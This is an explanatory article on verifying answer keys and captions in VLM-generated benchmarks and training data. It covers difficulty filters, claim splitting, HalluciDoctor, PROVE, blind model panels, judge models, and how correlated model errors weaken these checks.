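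Real filters are somewhere in between. In Guo's study, a typical single classifier agreed with about half of the wrong labels, perhaps because many of the classifiers had learned from labels with the same kinds of error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two text models both answered a four-option question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option more often than expected by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes examples in which three separately trained VLMs gave the same confident wrong answer about an image.

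The result is cleaner, but the finished benchmark is missing questions about the weaknesses that the generator and the filter model share. The filter model was wrong about the dice, so with the correct key this would have been the kind of hard question the developer was looking for. A filter model from another developer is more likely to keep such questions, but their keys would still be wrong.

*DRBENCHER* (2026), a text benchmark, used gpt-oss-120b both to write its questions and to filter them. To test whether this mattered, it repeated the filtering with a weaker Llama model, which kept 78.8% of the questions that had passed the first filter. Questions that passed both filters had the same answer keys both times, but a program had computed those keys, so changing the filter could not have altered them. The comparison doesn't show how many wrong keys either filter kept. In a separate evaluation,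 human reviewers judged 76% of the questions valid.

### Checking what the filter keeps

The most direct remedy is to check the items after filtering, when there are fewer of them and more of them are wrong. Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026), in *ARCH-B*, had programs assemble 2,200 questions that ask, for example, which photograph shows the building in a floor plan. They kept the 1,013 that at most two of four models answered correctly. Two researchers then reviewed each one without seeing which options the models had chosen:

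| Models that answered correctly | Questions after the filter | Questions in the final benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 33 (22%) |
| One | 256 | 77 (30%) |
| Two | 610 | 244 (40%) |

The more models had failed a question, the less likely it was to reach the final benchmark. Some questions were dropped to balance the question types, so not every dropped question was bad. The 33 questions that all four models had failed were also hard for other models, which answered only 28.65% of them correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

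Questions written by a VLM can have a low pass rate too. For the benchmark in *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), Qwen3.5-122B wrote questions about images, including some meant to be unanswerable from the image. After a filter selected the questions that were hardest to judge from the wording alone, only 926 of 4,066 supposedly unanswerable ones passed verification. Without a check of the unfiltered questions, the filter's effect on the pass rate is unknown.

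A benchmark can stay hard after its labels are checked. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had failed and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. The 36 classifiers not used in the filter scored 22% on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

A developer can also change the filter so that it collects fewer wrong keys:

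- **Require an occasional success.** *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) asked a VLM each question 11 times and kept those with one to five correct answers. At least one person also had to solve the question. A model that answers "twelve" every time never matches the key "eleven", so the item is dropped, as are sound questions that the model can never answer.
- **Leave out the evidence.** *CoverBench* (2024), a text benchmark, selected claims that models misjudged without the supporting document, because selecting ordinary mistakes would also have selected wrong labels. For visual questions, *DatBench* removes those that models can answer without the image. If a model can guess 40% of the sound items this way, 60% survive, and a 5% share of wrong keys can rise to about 8% at most.
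- **Treat near-total failure as a warning.** In Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Claude Opus 5.5 checked items on which at least 27 of 30 VLMs disagreed with the label, and the developers dropped the 835 it flagged.

Guo recommends that developers also run their filter on a relabelled dataset such as ImageNet and publish the error rate among the items that pass. For a benchmark of generated questions, this rate is only a rough warning, because the curve was off by 10 points on average even for ImageNet-V2. Hand-checking a random sample of the benchmark's own filtered questions gives better evidence. If the developer also checks a sample from before filtering, the formula gives c, the share of wrong keys that the filter kept. If 5% of keys are wrong before filtering and 33% after, and 14.2% of items pass, c is about 0.95. A much lower value would suggest that the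 filter model often makes the same mistakes as the generator.

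## Checking answers claim by claim and with programs

A generated description of a street is harder to check than a count of the dots on a pair of dice because it may contain thirty statements, most of them true. Jain, Barkur and colleagues (2026), in *A Glance Is All You Need*, examined generated captions that averaged 186 words. A model split each caption into claims, 29.3 on average, and judged 22.3 of them true and 7.0 false. Discarding every caption with a false claim would probably leave few captions, but a developer who judges each claim separately can delete the false ones and keep the rest.

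These captions came from CapMAS, a pipeline that already includes a check of this kind. It writes several captions for an image, splits them into claims, tests each claim against the image and rewrites the caption from the claims that pass. The judge still rejected about a quarter of the claims in the rewritten captions, but some of those may have been true, since the judge was also a model.

### Splitting an answer without changing its meaning

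Many pipelines, including the one by Jia and colleagues, use a language model to split text into claims. *IntroConformal* (2026) gives typical instructions, which require each claim to express one fact, make sense on its own and add nothing to the original. "A woman is holding a red umbrella and it is dripping" becomes "A woman is holding an umbrella", "The umbrella is red" and "The umbrella is dripping". *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) makes an exception when the same property has several values. It keeps "A red and blue car" whole because "the car is red" and "the car is blue" would contradict each other.

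Splitting a caption into separate claims can hide an error. Suppose a photograph shows a man with a black umbrella and a woman with a red one, but the caption says the man has the red umbrella. If the model splits the caption into "A man is holding an umbrella" and "There is a red umbrella", both claims are true and the check misses the error. *The Warrant Gap* (2026), which is about checking text, treats this loss of context as its main problem.

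Splitting an answer into claims can also create an error. The instructions in *IntroConformal* remove hedges, so "The building appears to be a school" becomes "The building is a school". If the building is a library, this turns a cautious guess into a false claim. The same instructions leave out interpretations such as "a serene backdrop", so these go unchecked, although they remain in the original answer and a model may later train on them.

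It isn't clear that splitting makes a check more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), which checked statements against text documents, splitting each statement into two to four facts left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged and made the check two to four times as expensive. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), also on text, found that splitting helped when each part came with its own evidence and a reliable label, but otherwise made no difference or did harm. Splitting may help more with captions, which contain many more claims than these statements. A developer who wants to repair a caption also has to locate the error, whether or not splitting makes the check more accurate.

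### How HalluciDoctor checks a description

In 2023, Yu and colleagues applied this idea to the data that text-only GPT-4 had written for LLaVA. Their pipeline, HalluciDoctor, has five steps:

1. A parser extracts short phrases about objects, attributes and relations from the description, such as "man next to river".
2. ChatGPT writes a question for each phrase, such as "What is the man's proximity to the river?"
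3. Three VLMs (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) answer the question from the image, without the description.
4. A small language model scores how well each answer agrees with the phrase, from 0 to 1.
5. The pipeline averages the three scores. If the average is below 0.5, it treats the phrase as a hallucination, and ChatGPT removes it from the description.

The average is called the ConScore. For a phrase a and m models, where aₓ is the answer of model x and B is the agreement score,

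ConScore = (1/m) × Σ B(a, aₓ)

For example, one description says that people have gathered to fly kites, but the photograph shows them sitting and watching. When asked "What are the people doing?", the models might answer "sitting on the grass", "watching something" and "flying kites". With invented agreement scores of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.95, the ConScore is 1.10 / 3, or about 0.37, and ChatGPT removes the kites from the description. If the second model had also answered "flying kites" and scored 0.95, the ConScore would have been 0.65 and ChatGPT would have kept them.

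With three models and scores close to 0 or 1, the rule is effectively a majority vote. It works when the models make different mistakes. If two of them wrongly detect kites because the picture shows a crowd in a park, the hallucination passes the vote. Panels of models used as judges have the same weakness.

The pipeline also misses some kinds of error. The instructions for writing questions rule out "How many", so no question asks directly for a number. Faulty inferences can get through too. In one published example, the pipeline edited a description of a girl reading in a purple room, removing a bird and several details about where things were. It kept the remark that two teddy bears were probably related to the girl's playtime, which can't be determined from the photograph.

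Yu and colleagues tried several cut-offs. For each one, they fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on the corrected data and measured how often it hallucinated. They also tested it on MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning:

| Cut-off | Average hallucination rate | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 21.7% | 1,148.9 |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 1,153.2 |
| 0.3 | 16.1% | 1,178.6 |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 1,207.2 |
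| 0.7 | 14.2% | 1,012.9 |
| 0.9 | 13.6% | 739.1 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed the hallucination rate but lowered the model's MME score by 39%. Yu and colleagues suspect that a high cut-off removes almost every phrase, including true ones, which raises the false reject rate for almost no gain. They chose 0.5 based on results from the same tests they used to report the method's benefit, so the reported benefit may be slightly too large.

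### How much of LLaVA's data is hallucinated

To measure hallucinations in the data itself, Yu and colleagues extended an older measure called CHAIR, which gives the share of objects in a description that are not in the image. The extended version counts sentences and has a separate rate for each kind of error. The rate for objects is

CHAIR (objects) = sentences with a nonexistent object / all sentences

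If one sentence in a ten-sentence description mentions two invented objects, the rate for objects is 10%. The rates for relations and attributes work the same way, but include only objects that exist, so that an invented dog with an invented collar doesn't count twice.

They applied it to LLaVA's 158,000 samples and to a smaller set of about 3,500 descriptions that ChatGPT had refined for MiniGPT-4:

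| Dataset | Nonexistent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| LLaVA, corrected | 8.3% | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| MiniGPT-4's data, original | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| MiniGPT-4's data, corrected | 13.3% | 21.7% | 23.8% |

The corrected LLaVA descriptions were only about 9% shorter, so the rates didn't fall simply because most of the text was gone. Yu and colleagues also give a figure of 32.6% for the original data, which is the average of its three rates, not the share of sentences with a hallucination. That share must be at least 36.0%, and it could be much higher if the three kinds of error mostly occur in different sentences.

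All these rates come from automated checks, not human review. Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around whatever a text prompt names, checked which objects were in each image. BLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, checked relations and attributes. Both models can accept a wrong claim or reject a correct one.

If a detector finds an object that isn't there, the audit misses a hallucination. Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) report in *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* that Grounding DINO often draws a box even when the target is absent. They tested it on specialised images such as chest X-rays and diseased coffee leaves, so the problem may be smaller on the everyday photographs in LLaVA's data. A detector can also miss an object that is there, and the audit then counts a true sentence as a hallucination. A hand check in *DASH* (2025) found that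 another detector, OWLv2, missed clearly visible pots and faucets, didn't count vans as cars, and didn't recognise plush mice and coloured eggs.

The rates after correction are less certain than the original ones because two of the three models that checked the data, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, are successors of BLIP, which measured the rates. If all three BLIP models accept the same wrong relation, it stays in the data and the audit counts it as correct.

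People checked a small part of the data, rating 200 samples from each version. The total accuracy score rose from 371 to 451 after correction, while the general quality score barely changed, from 412 to 405. If each sample could earn up to three points, as in the team's other human evaluation, the corrected data earned about 75% of the possible accuracy points. These ratings support the claim that the correction helped, but they can't confirm the percentages in the table.

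### Training on the corrected data

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the original and the corrected LLaVA data, keeping everything else the same. They then had the models describe 500 new photographs and applied the extended CHAIR measure to the descriptions:

| Model and training data | Nonexistent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, original | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% | 1,148.9 |
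| MiniGPT-4, corrected | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% | 1,207.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl, original | 32.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% | 1,243.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl, corrected | 22.2% | 21.1% | 24.2% | 1,325.3 |

The 500 photographs had human annotations, but the team added labels from detectors, so the first three columns have some of the same weaknesses as the audit. The gains on MME and POPE are better evidence because both tests are based on human annotations. On the version of POPE that asks about common objects missing from the picture, MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 74.0%. *RePOPE* (2025) found enough wrong labels in POPE to change the ranking of models, but both versions of MiniGPT-4 were scored against the same labels, so label errors are unlikely to explain a gain of eight points.

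The models and data are all from 2023. A current VLM that sees the image makes fewer errors of this kind, so the same correction would have fewer errors to remove but could still delete true phrases.

### PROVE: a program for every question

HalluciDoctor depends on VLMs that can recognize what is in the image. *Trust but Verify*, which Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues presented at the ICCV conference in 2025, introduces PROVE, a benchmark that starts instead from descriptions that people wrote. It uses 5,000 photographs from the DOCCI dataset, with captions that average 136 words.

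A language model had already turned each caption into a scene graph, a list of objects with their attributes and the relations between them. The graphs contain about 41 entries per image. GPT-4o received the caption and graph and wrote 10 to 15 questions with answers. For each question, it also wrote a short Python program that had to find the answer in the graph.

One question asks for the colour of the planes on the concrete, and the answer is blue and white. In words, the program does the following:

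1. Go through the objects in the scene graph one by one.
2. If an object has the name "planes", look up its attributes and return the value stored under "color".
3. If no object has that name, return nothing.

The program returns "blue and white". A second model compares the meaning of this result with that of GPT-4o's answer, and the item passes because the two match.

Prabhu and colleagues discarded the items whose programs failed to run properly (18.3% of programs) or returned a different answer (9.8%). They then removed about half of the rest because the questions were trivial, incomplete, awkward or repetitive, or because a model classified the answer as unsupported by the image. One question they removed was about the material of a stadium's "horizontal concrete bar". The finished benchmark has 10,600 items, about two per photograph.

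Three people each judged 170 of the finished items, and by majority vote 98.2% of the answers were correct. That is about three wrong answers, and with a sample of this size the true error rate could be about 1% to 5%. This is still a good result, but several filters and detailed human captions contributed to it, so it can't be credited to the programs alone. The sample also contained only items that had passed, so it can't be used to estimate the false reject rate.

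### What a matching program proves

If a program returns the right value, the answer agrees with the scene graph, but the graph itself may be wrong. If the caption's author had written "blue and white" about planes that were grey and white, the graph would contain the same mistake, GPT-4o would use it as the answer, and the program would confirm it. Running the program is still useful because it catches answers in which GPT-4o departs from the graph, and generated answers often contain invented details.

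The program may also check less than the answer contains. The program for the planes does not check whether they are on the concrete, so it would return the same colour if they were in the air. In another item, the answer places several cargo carts to the left and right in front of a jetBlue plane. The program returns only that there are several carts and that they are grouped together, so their position was not checked.

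Some questions have no answer in the graph. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of asking how a scene would change if a vehicle's windows were tinted dark. The answer, that it might be harder to see inside, is sensible, but it comes from general knowledge, so a program can confirm only that the vehicle has windows.

In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) check answers by running tools on the image. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash write each question with an answer and a plan for finding that answer. Separate tools follow the plan to find objects, estimate distances and read text. A language model that can't see the image then receives only the question and the tools' results, and the item passes if the model reaches the same answer. In repeated random samples, people found 96.06% of the answers correct, which would mean about 230 wrong answers in the 5,900 items.

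This method doesn't need a caption, but it depends on accurate tools. If the text-reading tool misreads a shop sign, the pipeline will usually discard a correct answer. A wrong answer passes the check if the tool and the question writer misread the sign in the same way, which is most likely when the sign is small or blurred.

### When true claims look false

Even a careful caption leaves things out, which causes the same problem as with LLaVA's text-only judge. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of a caption that mentions four puppies on a rug but not that they are labradoodles, so a model loses credit for correctly naming the breed. In another example in *Trust but Verify*, taken from an older benchmark, the model is told to notice a bookshelf of children's books. This is marked as misleading in the answer key because the image description does not mention a bookshelf, although one could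 still be in the image.

Object annotations also have gaps. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel COCO's 5,000 validation images, which raised the number of labelled objects by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Some of the increase came from different rules, such as labelling every member of a group, so the team also had experts look for missing objects in a sample of 600 images. The original labels had missed 13.1% of the visible objects, and the new ones missed 6.1%.

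When most claims are true, a gap of 13.1% in the labels can make many of a check's flags wrong. Suppose a generator names 100 objects, and 90 of them are in the pictures. A check against the original labels would flag the 10 that are not, but also about 12 that are, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. In practice the share of wrong flags is probably lower, because most of the objects missing from the labels are small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and that annotators largely agreed on, the number of missing boxes fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

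PROVE measured this effect directly. It scores a tested model's truthfulness by splitting the model's reply into claims and counting those that match the scene graph or that Grounding DINO finds in the image. On average, this score was 11% too high compared with people's judgements. When Prabhu and colleagues used the graph alone, the score was 15% too low, and its correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.39. So the graph alone rejects too many true claims and the detector accepts too many false ones, but using both is better than using only the graph.

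In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a model first lists the differences between a generated caption and the reference caption, then checks each disputed claim against the image. A detail that is missing from the reference counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it or doesn't show it. If the model can't tell from the image whether a claim is true, the claim passes. This keeps true details such as the breed of the puppies, but it also lets some guesses through. Developers may prefer to delete doubtful claims from training data, since a missing detail usually does less harm than a false one.

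### Answers fixed by construction

A developer can avoid much of this checking by changing the image in a known way and asking about the change. For example, a developer who pastes a cooking pot into a photograph of an office knows that the answer to "Is there a cooking pot in this image?" is yes, without needing a model to check the image.

Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOHALLUSION*, use this method to write questions that tempt a model to rely on expectation. They start with generated scenes or photographs from COCO and change them in one of three ways:

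- **Insert something unexpected**, such as the pot in the office, and ask whether it is there.
- **Insert one object of a familiar pair**, such as a coffee maker, and ask about the other, such as coffee beans.
- **Remove an object that belongs in the scene**, and ask whether it is still there.

The answer may be wrong if the edit fails. An image model removes the object by painting over it, and it may leave part of the object visible or paint a new one. The detector may also have missed coffee beans that were already on a shelf. Inserting an object is safer. Wu and colleagues take a picture of the object from an image model or a database, cut the object out and paste it in, so no image model has to redraw the scene. The result looks artificial, but the object is there unless its picture was wrong or removing the background also removed part of it.

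For questions about position, the pipeline also detects the objects, draws a box around each one and compares the centres of the boxes. If the centre of the pot is higher in the picture than the centre of the desk, the key is "above". A person might instead say that the pot is behind the desk, because things farther away also tend to appear higher in a picture. The key to these questions depends on a detector and a geometric rule, so the edit alone no longer guarantees it.

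Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the answer key may be unreliable if an editing step fails, and add a test that doesn't need one. They ask a model about the same object several times, with different amounts of information about the scene. If the model answers both yes and no, one of the answers must be wrong. When they inserted unexpected objects into generated scenes, this test found contradictions in GPT-4V-Turbo's answers in 92.5% of cases, while comparison with the answer key found errors in 80.0%. But a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, so the test can't be used to correct the key. It also misses mistakes that a model makes every time.

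They also inspected the cases in which a model seemed to fail, and found that the pipeline evaluated 92.6% of the questions and answers correctly. The other 7.4% may include wrong answer keys as well as mistakes by GPT-4V-Turbo, which compared the answers with the keys. Inspecting only failures has the same effect as a difficulty filter, so the error rate among all the generated questions may be lower.

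The size of the pasted object also matters. GPT-4V-Turbo wrongly answered 78.5% of questions about whether an object was present when the object was 100 pixels wide in a picture 1,024 pixels wide, compared with 43.5% when it was 400 pixels wide. The answer key is correct at both sizes, but questions about the smaller objects test whether the model can detect them more than whether it relies on expectation. Wu and colleagues chose 200 pixels as a compromise and inspected the items by hand before assembling the final benchmark, on which GPT-4V-Turbo scored 66.0%.

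The same method can produce training data. Yu and colleagues inserted objects into scenes where they rarely occur and added a sentence to each description saying the object was there. When they added this data to the corrected LLaVA set, the share of MiniGPT-4's sentences that mentioned a nonexistent object fell from 19.6% to 16.6%. Knowing which object was inserted doesn't help a developer verify the rest of the description, so the other sentences must be checked separately.

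## Checking answers with other models

Scene graphs, detectors and known edits can settle only some answers. To check the rest, developers often ask other VLMs. Take a photograph of a chair with five legs, the question "How many legs does the chair have?" and the wrong key "four". A developer can set up the check in three ways:

- **A blind panel.** Several VLMs receive the image and the question but not the key. If they all answer "five", the developer flags the item.
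- **A judge that sees the key.** A VLM receives the image, the question and the answer "four", and decides whether that answer is correct.
- **A test with the image removed.** Models receive only the question. If they answer "four", they have matched the key without looking at the chair.

| Design | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind panel | Wrong keys that the models can correct from the image | Wrong keys that match a mistake the models share |
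| Judge that sees the key | Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and unreadable images | Plausible wrong keys that the judge accepts too easily |
| Image removed | Questions that models can answer from the wording or from general knowledge | Most wrong keys |

The third test catches the chair question, but only because its wrong key is the answer most people would expect. It would also remove the same question about an ordinary four-legged chair, where the key is right. If the key were "six", models without the image would not give that answer, and the item would look like a good visual question.

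### What blind panels find

The clearest recent evidence on blind panels comes from a text benchmark, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that students compiled from online sources. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same option, which differed from the answer key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

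MMLU-Redux, an expert review from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), had already corrected 34 of those 69 keys. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions unresolved. So at least 63 of the 69 keys (91%) were wrong. One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. The keyed answer is that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only what a country produces.

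The models' shared answer was correct for 61 of the 63 questions. One of the remaining two had no fully correct option, and for the other, the experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer. A developer who automatically replaced every disputed key with the models' answer would therefore have introduced two new errors.

The panel also missed 51 (60%) of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected among these questions. It flagged a key only when all twelve models disagreed with it, so a single model that agreed with a wrong key was enough to leave it in the test. Some models may also have memorised wrong keys, because MMLU has been public for years. A newly generated benchmark would not have that problem at first.

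A looser rule flags more items, but more of the flags need checking. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave medical text questions to twelve models, and all twelve were marked wrong on 107 of them. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same wrong option. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged the answer key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 (61%), compared with 60 of the 445 questions (13%) on which the four leading models disagreed. These judgements also came from a model, which may share the other models' mistakes.

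For a small set of statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had people review every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They confirmed two wrong answer keys. The other questions were hard, needed an image or depended on another question that the models hadn't received. A panel of VLMs will also flag correct answer keys when a picture is too small or blurred for the models to read.

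Results from text probably overstate how well a panel works on images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that people find easy, and 73% of the remaining wrong answers involved visual perception. In one prompt, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several developers got it wrong. If a generator had written the correct answer key for that question, a panel could well have flagged it as an error.

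The same doubt applies to the 134 possibly wrong answer keys that Degtiarev and colleagues found in MMStar using three small VLMs. The models flagged 14.4% of the questions on fine-grained perception, but only 4.4% to 6.8% of those on mathematics and reasoning. More of the perception questions may have wrong keys, or the three models may share more mistakes on them, and only a person looking at the images can tell which.

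The software must also keep the answer key out of the models' answers. An early version of the program by Degtiarev and colleagues sometimes filled in a model's answer from the key. When they fixed this, the number of unanimous disagreements with the key rose elevenfold. Yes-or-no questions are also poorly suited to a panel, because any two models that reject the key's answer must give the same answer.

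### DatBench: a judge that sees the key

To build DatBench, the DatologyAI team cleaned 33 existing VLM datasets with a judge model that was given the answer key (*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, 2026). Most of these datasets were not generated by VLMs, so their error rates don't directly apply to VLM-generated data, but a developer could filter generated items the same way.

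The filter first has 27 fairly small VLMs answer the questions and selects those that every model gets wrong. GPT-5.2 then receives each selected question with its image and answer key, and checks for three faults: an ambiguous question, a wrong key, or an image with too little detail. The filter removes the question if GPT-5.2 finds any of these. The team gave GPT-5.2 the key because earlier work suggests that models are better at checking an answer than at producing one.

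The filter removed 13,981 of 460,325 questions, or 3.0%. The highest rate for any of the nine abilities in DatBench was 42.07%, for spatial reasoning. The paper's introduction gives this as the rate for a set of questions about driving scenes, but the figure actually covers three datasets together:

| Dataset | Questions | Removed | Ambiguous | Wrong key | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
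| MME-RealWorld, driving | 5,004 | 2,198 (43.9%) | 2,076 | 1,723 | 759 |
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,342 (49.8%) | 1,197 | 898 | 1,015 |
| RealWorldQA | 764 | 20 (2.6%) | 12 | 18 | 1 |
| All three | 8,462 | 3,560 (42.1%) | 3,285 | 2,639 | 1,775 |

The last three columns add up to more than the number removed because the judge often marked several faults in one question. The team names low resolution as the main cause, but it is the least common of the three faults in the combined figures. Ambiguity is the most common, marked in 92% of the removed questions.

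The judge marked a wrong key on 2,639 questions, or 31% of the total, but it was instructed to use that mark for unreadable images and for questions with several valid answers too. Of the 3,560 removed questions, all but 275 were also marked as ambiguous. So at most 275 questions, or 3.2% of the total, were marked as having a wrong key but not as ambiguous. Some of the ambiguous questions surely have wrong keys as well, but the published counts don't show how many, so the 42% of questions removed can't be taken as the share with wrong keys.

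The counts are more informative for OCR-VQA, a set of questions about book covers. The filter removed 5,531 of its questions. Of these, 3,506 were marked as ambiguous and 547 as low resolution. That leaves at least 1,478 marked only for a wrong answer key, and more if some questions had both of the other marks.

The judge will also have removed some good questions. It was told that no current model had answered the question correctly and that it should reject the answer key when in doubt. The DatologyAI team warns that a judge may mistake valid specialist reasoning for an error, and accepts losing some valid hard questions. That is reasonable when starting with 460,000 questions, but for a developer with 500 expensive medical images, the same instructions could remove many of the questions that make the benchmark useful.

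The filter also misses errors, because a question reaches the judge only if all 27 models fail it. If each model independently had a 5% chance of matching a particular wrong answer key, the chance that none matched it would be 0.95^27, or about 25%, so about three quarters of such keys would never reach the judge. Real models make overlapping mistakes, which changes the figure, but the judge still never sees a question if even one weak model matches its wrong key.

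### VisionFoundry: measuring a judge by hand

A developer can measure both kinds of mistake by checking what the judge rejects as well as what it keeps. *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) did this for a pipeline that produces training data. GPT-5.2 writes a question, an answer and an image prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image makes the picture. A model then combines the question and answer into one statement, such as "The dumpster is closer to the camera." The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the picture and the statement and replies yes or no. After a no, the pipeline may edit or regenerate the picture, and it discards the item if the picture still fails.

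Zhou and colleagues ran the pipeline until it had kept 100 items, which took 140 candidates, and checked all 140 by hand:

| | Judge keeps | Judge discards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good items | 99 | 10 | 109 |
| Bad items | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 140 |

Before the check, 31 of 140 items (22.1%) were bad. Of the 100 items that passed, 1 was bad. On this sample, the judge wrongly accepted 1 of the 31 bad items (3.2%) and wrongly rejected 10 of the 109 good ones (9.2%), which is a good trade when the pipeline can easily make more.

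One error in a sample of 100 leaves the true error rate uncertain. If 3% of the items the judge keeps were bad, about one in five samples of that size would still contain at most one bad item. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the sample reasonably well, runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the finished training set of 10,000 items could contain anywhere from three to about 540 bad ones. The false accept rate is even less certain because it is based on only 31 bad items. Its interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%.

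The average may also hide differences between tasks. The training set covers ten tasks, from colour to viewpoint, and 100 kept items are too few to estimate a rate for each. In the published examples of its mistakes, the judge kept a statement that a sailboat's bow points left, although it points right in the picture, and rejected a correct statement that a forklift faces the camera. Both mistakes are about direction, so a developer who wants data for that task should check more of it by hand.

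The judge saw the proposed answer and was instructed to ignore minor details. In a blind check, the judge would answer which way the bow points without seeing the proposed answer, and the two answers would then be compared. This might catch the sailboat error, because the judge couldn't simply agree with "left". But if Gemini 3 Pro perceives the bow as pointing left, hiding the proposed answer won't help.

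### What removing the image can show

DatBench also gives the same 27 models each question without its image, and removes the question if enough of them answer correctly. For most open-ended questions, one correct answer is enough. The threshold is usually higher for multiple-choice questions, to allow for guessing. This test removed 54% of all the questions, far more than the judge did.

The DatologyAI team reports that models can answer over 70% of the questions in VQA v2 without the image. That figure depends heavily on counting a question as answerable if just one of 27 models gets it right. Many VQA v2 questions have yes or no as the answer, and if 27 models each guess at random, at least one will almost certainly be right. Some of the removed questions therefore do depend on the image, and a model guessed correctly by luck. Others are easy to guess because one answer is much more common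 than the rest, such as "What color is the toilet?", where the answer is usually white.

Degtiarev and colleagues estimated how much of the effect is due to chance. On 303 of MMStar's 1,500 questions (20.2%), their three models were on average just as accurate without the image as with it. When they shuffled the no-image results among the questions, the figure was still 17.0%. Only the remaining 3.2 percentage points reflect how easy particular questions are to answer without the image.

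All three models were wrong on 164 of the 303 questions both with and without the image, and all three were correct without the image on only 26. The 164 questions may be hard, or their answer keys may be wrong. Testing without images can't distinguish between these explanations, so a developer looking for wrong keys also needs to see which answers the models gave with the image.

### Why three agreeing judges are not three independent witnesses

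Many developers try to make a check more reliable by adding judges. Qi and Wang, for example, used three. As with HalluciDoctor's three models, adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes.

Suppose three judges check 1,000 bad items and each wrongly accepts 200 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will accept about 8 of the bad items (1,000 × 0.2³). But if 100 of the items fool every judge, perhaps because they show boats from an awkward angle, and each judge also accepts a random 100 of the other 900, then all three will accept those 100 items and about one other (900 × (1/9)³ ≈ 1.2), even though each judge still accepts 200.

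| Judges that must all accept | Bad items kept, unrelated mistakes | Bad items kept, 100 shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 40 | 111 |
| Three | 8 | 101 |

When the judges make the same mistakes, the third judge removes only 10 more bad items, and it also removes good ones. If each judge rejects a random 10% of the good items, requiring all three to accept an item discards 27% of the good ones.

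Models give the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared how 71 text models answered MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second collection of questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The paper also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who used a different measure of similarity and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

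The overlap may be just as high for VLMs. Degtiarev and colleagues tested three models on MMStar. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. After the team shuffled the questions, the figure was 26% to 27%.

Wrong answer keys may account for some of this agreement. If a key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, the study counts them as making the same mistake. Wrong keys cause a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors, so they may partly explain why these models seem to make such similar mistakes. They are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, because the 60% average includes many weaker models, and to reach it, models must also give the same wrong answers to questions with correct keys.

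*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that text models with similar accuracy on two sets of hard reasoning questions can still give very different answers. A developer should therefore measure how much the errors of its chosen judges overlap. This requires a few hundred items that people have checked. The developer counts how many of the bad items each judge accepts, and how many all the judges accept.

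### How much judges from different developers help

Models from different developers usually have different training data and methods, so they should share fewer mistakes. In the example of 1,000 bad items, suppose that shared mistakes now account for only 50 of the 200 bad items each judge accepts. All three judges then accept about 54 bad items instead of 101, a much larger drop than adding the third judge produced.

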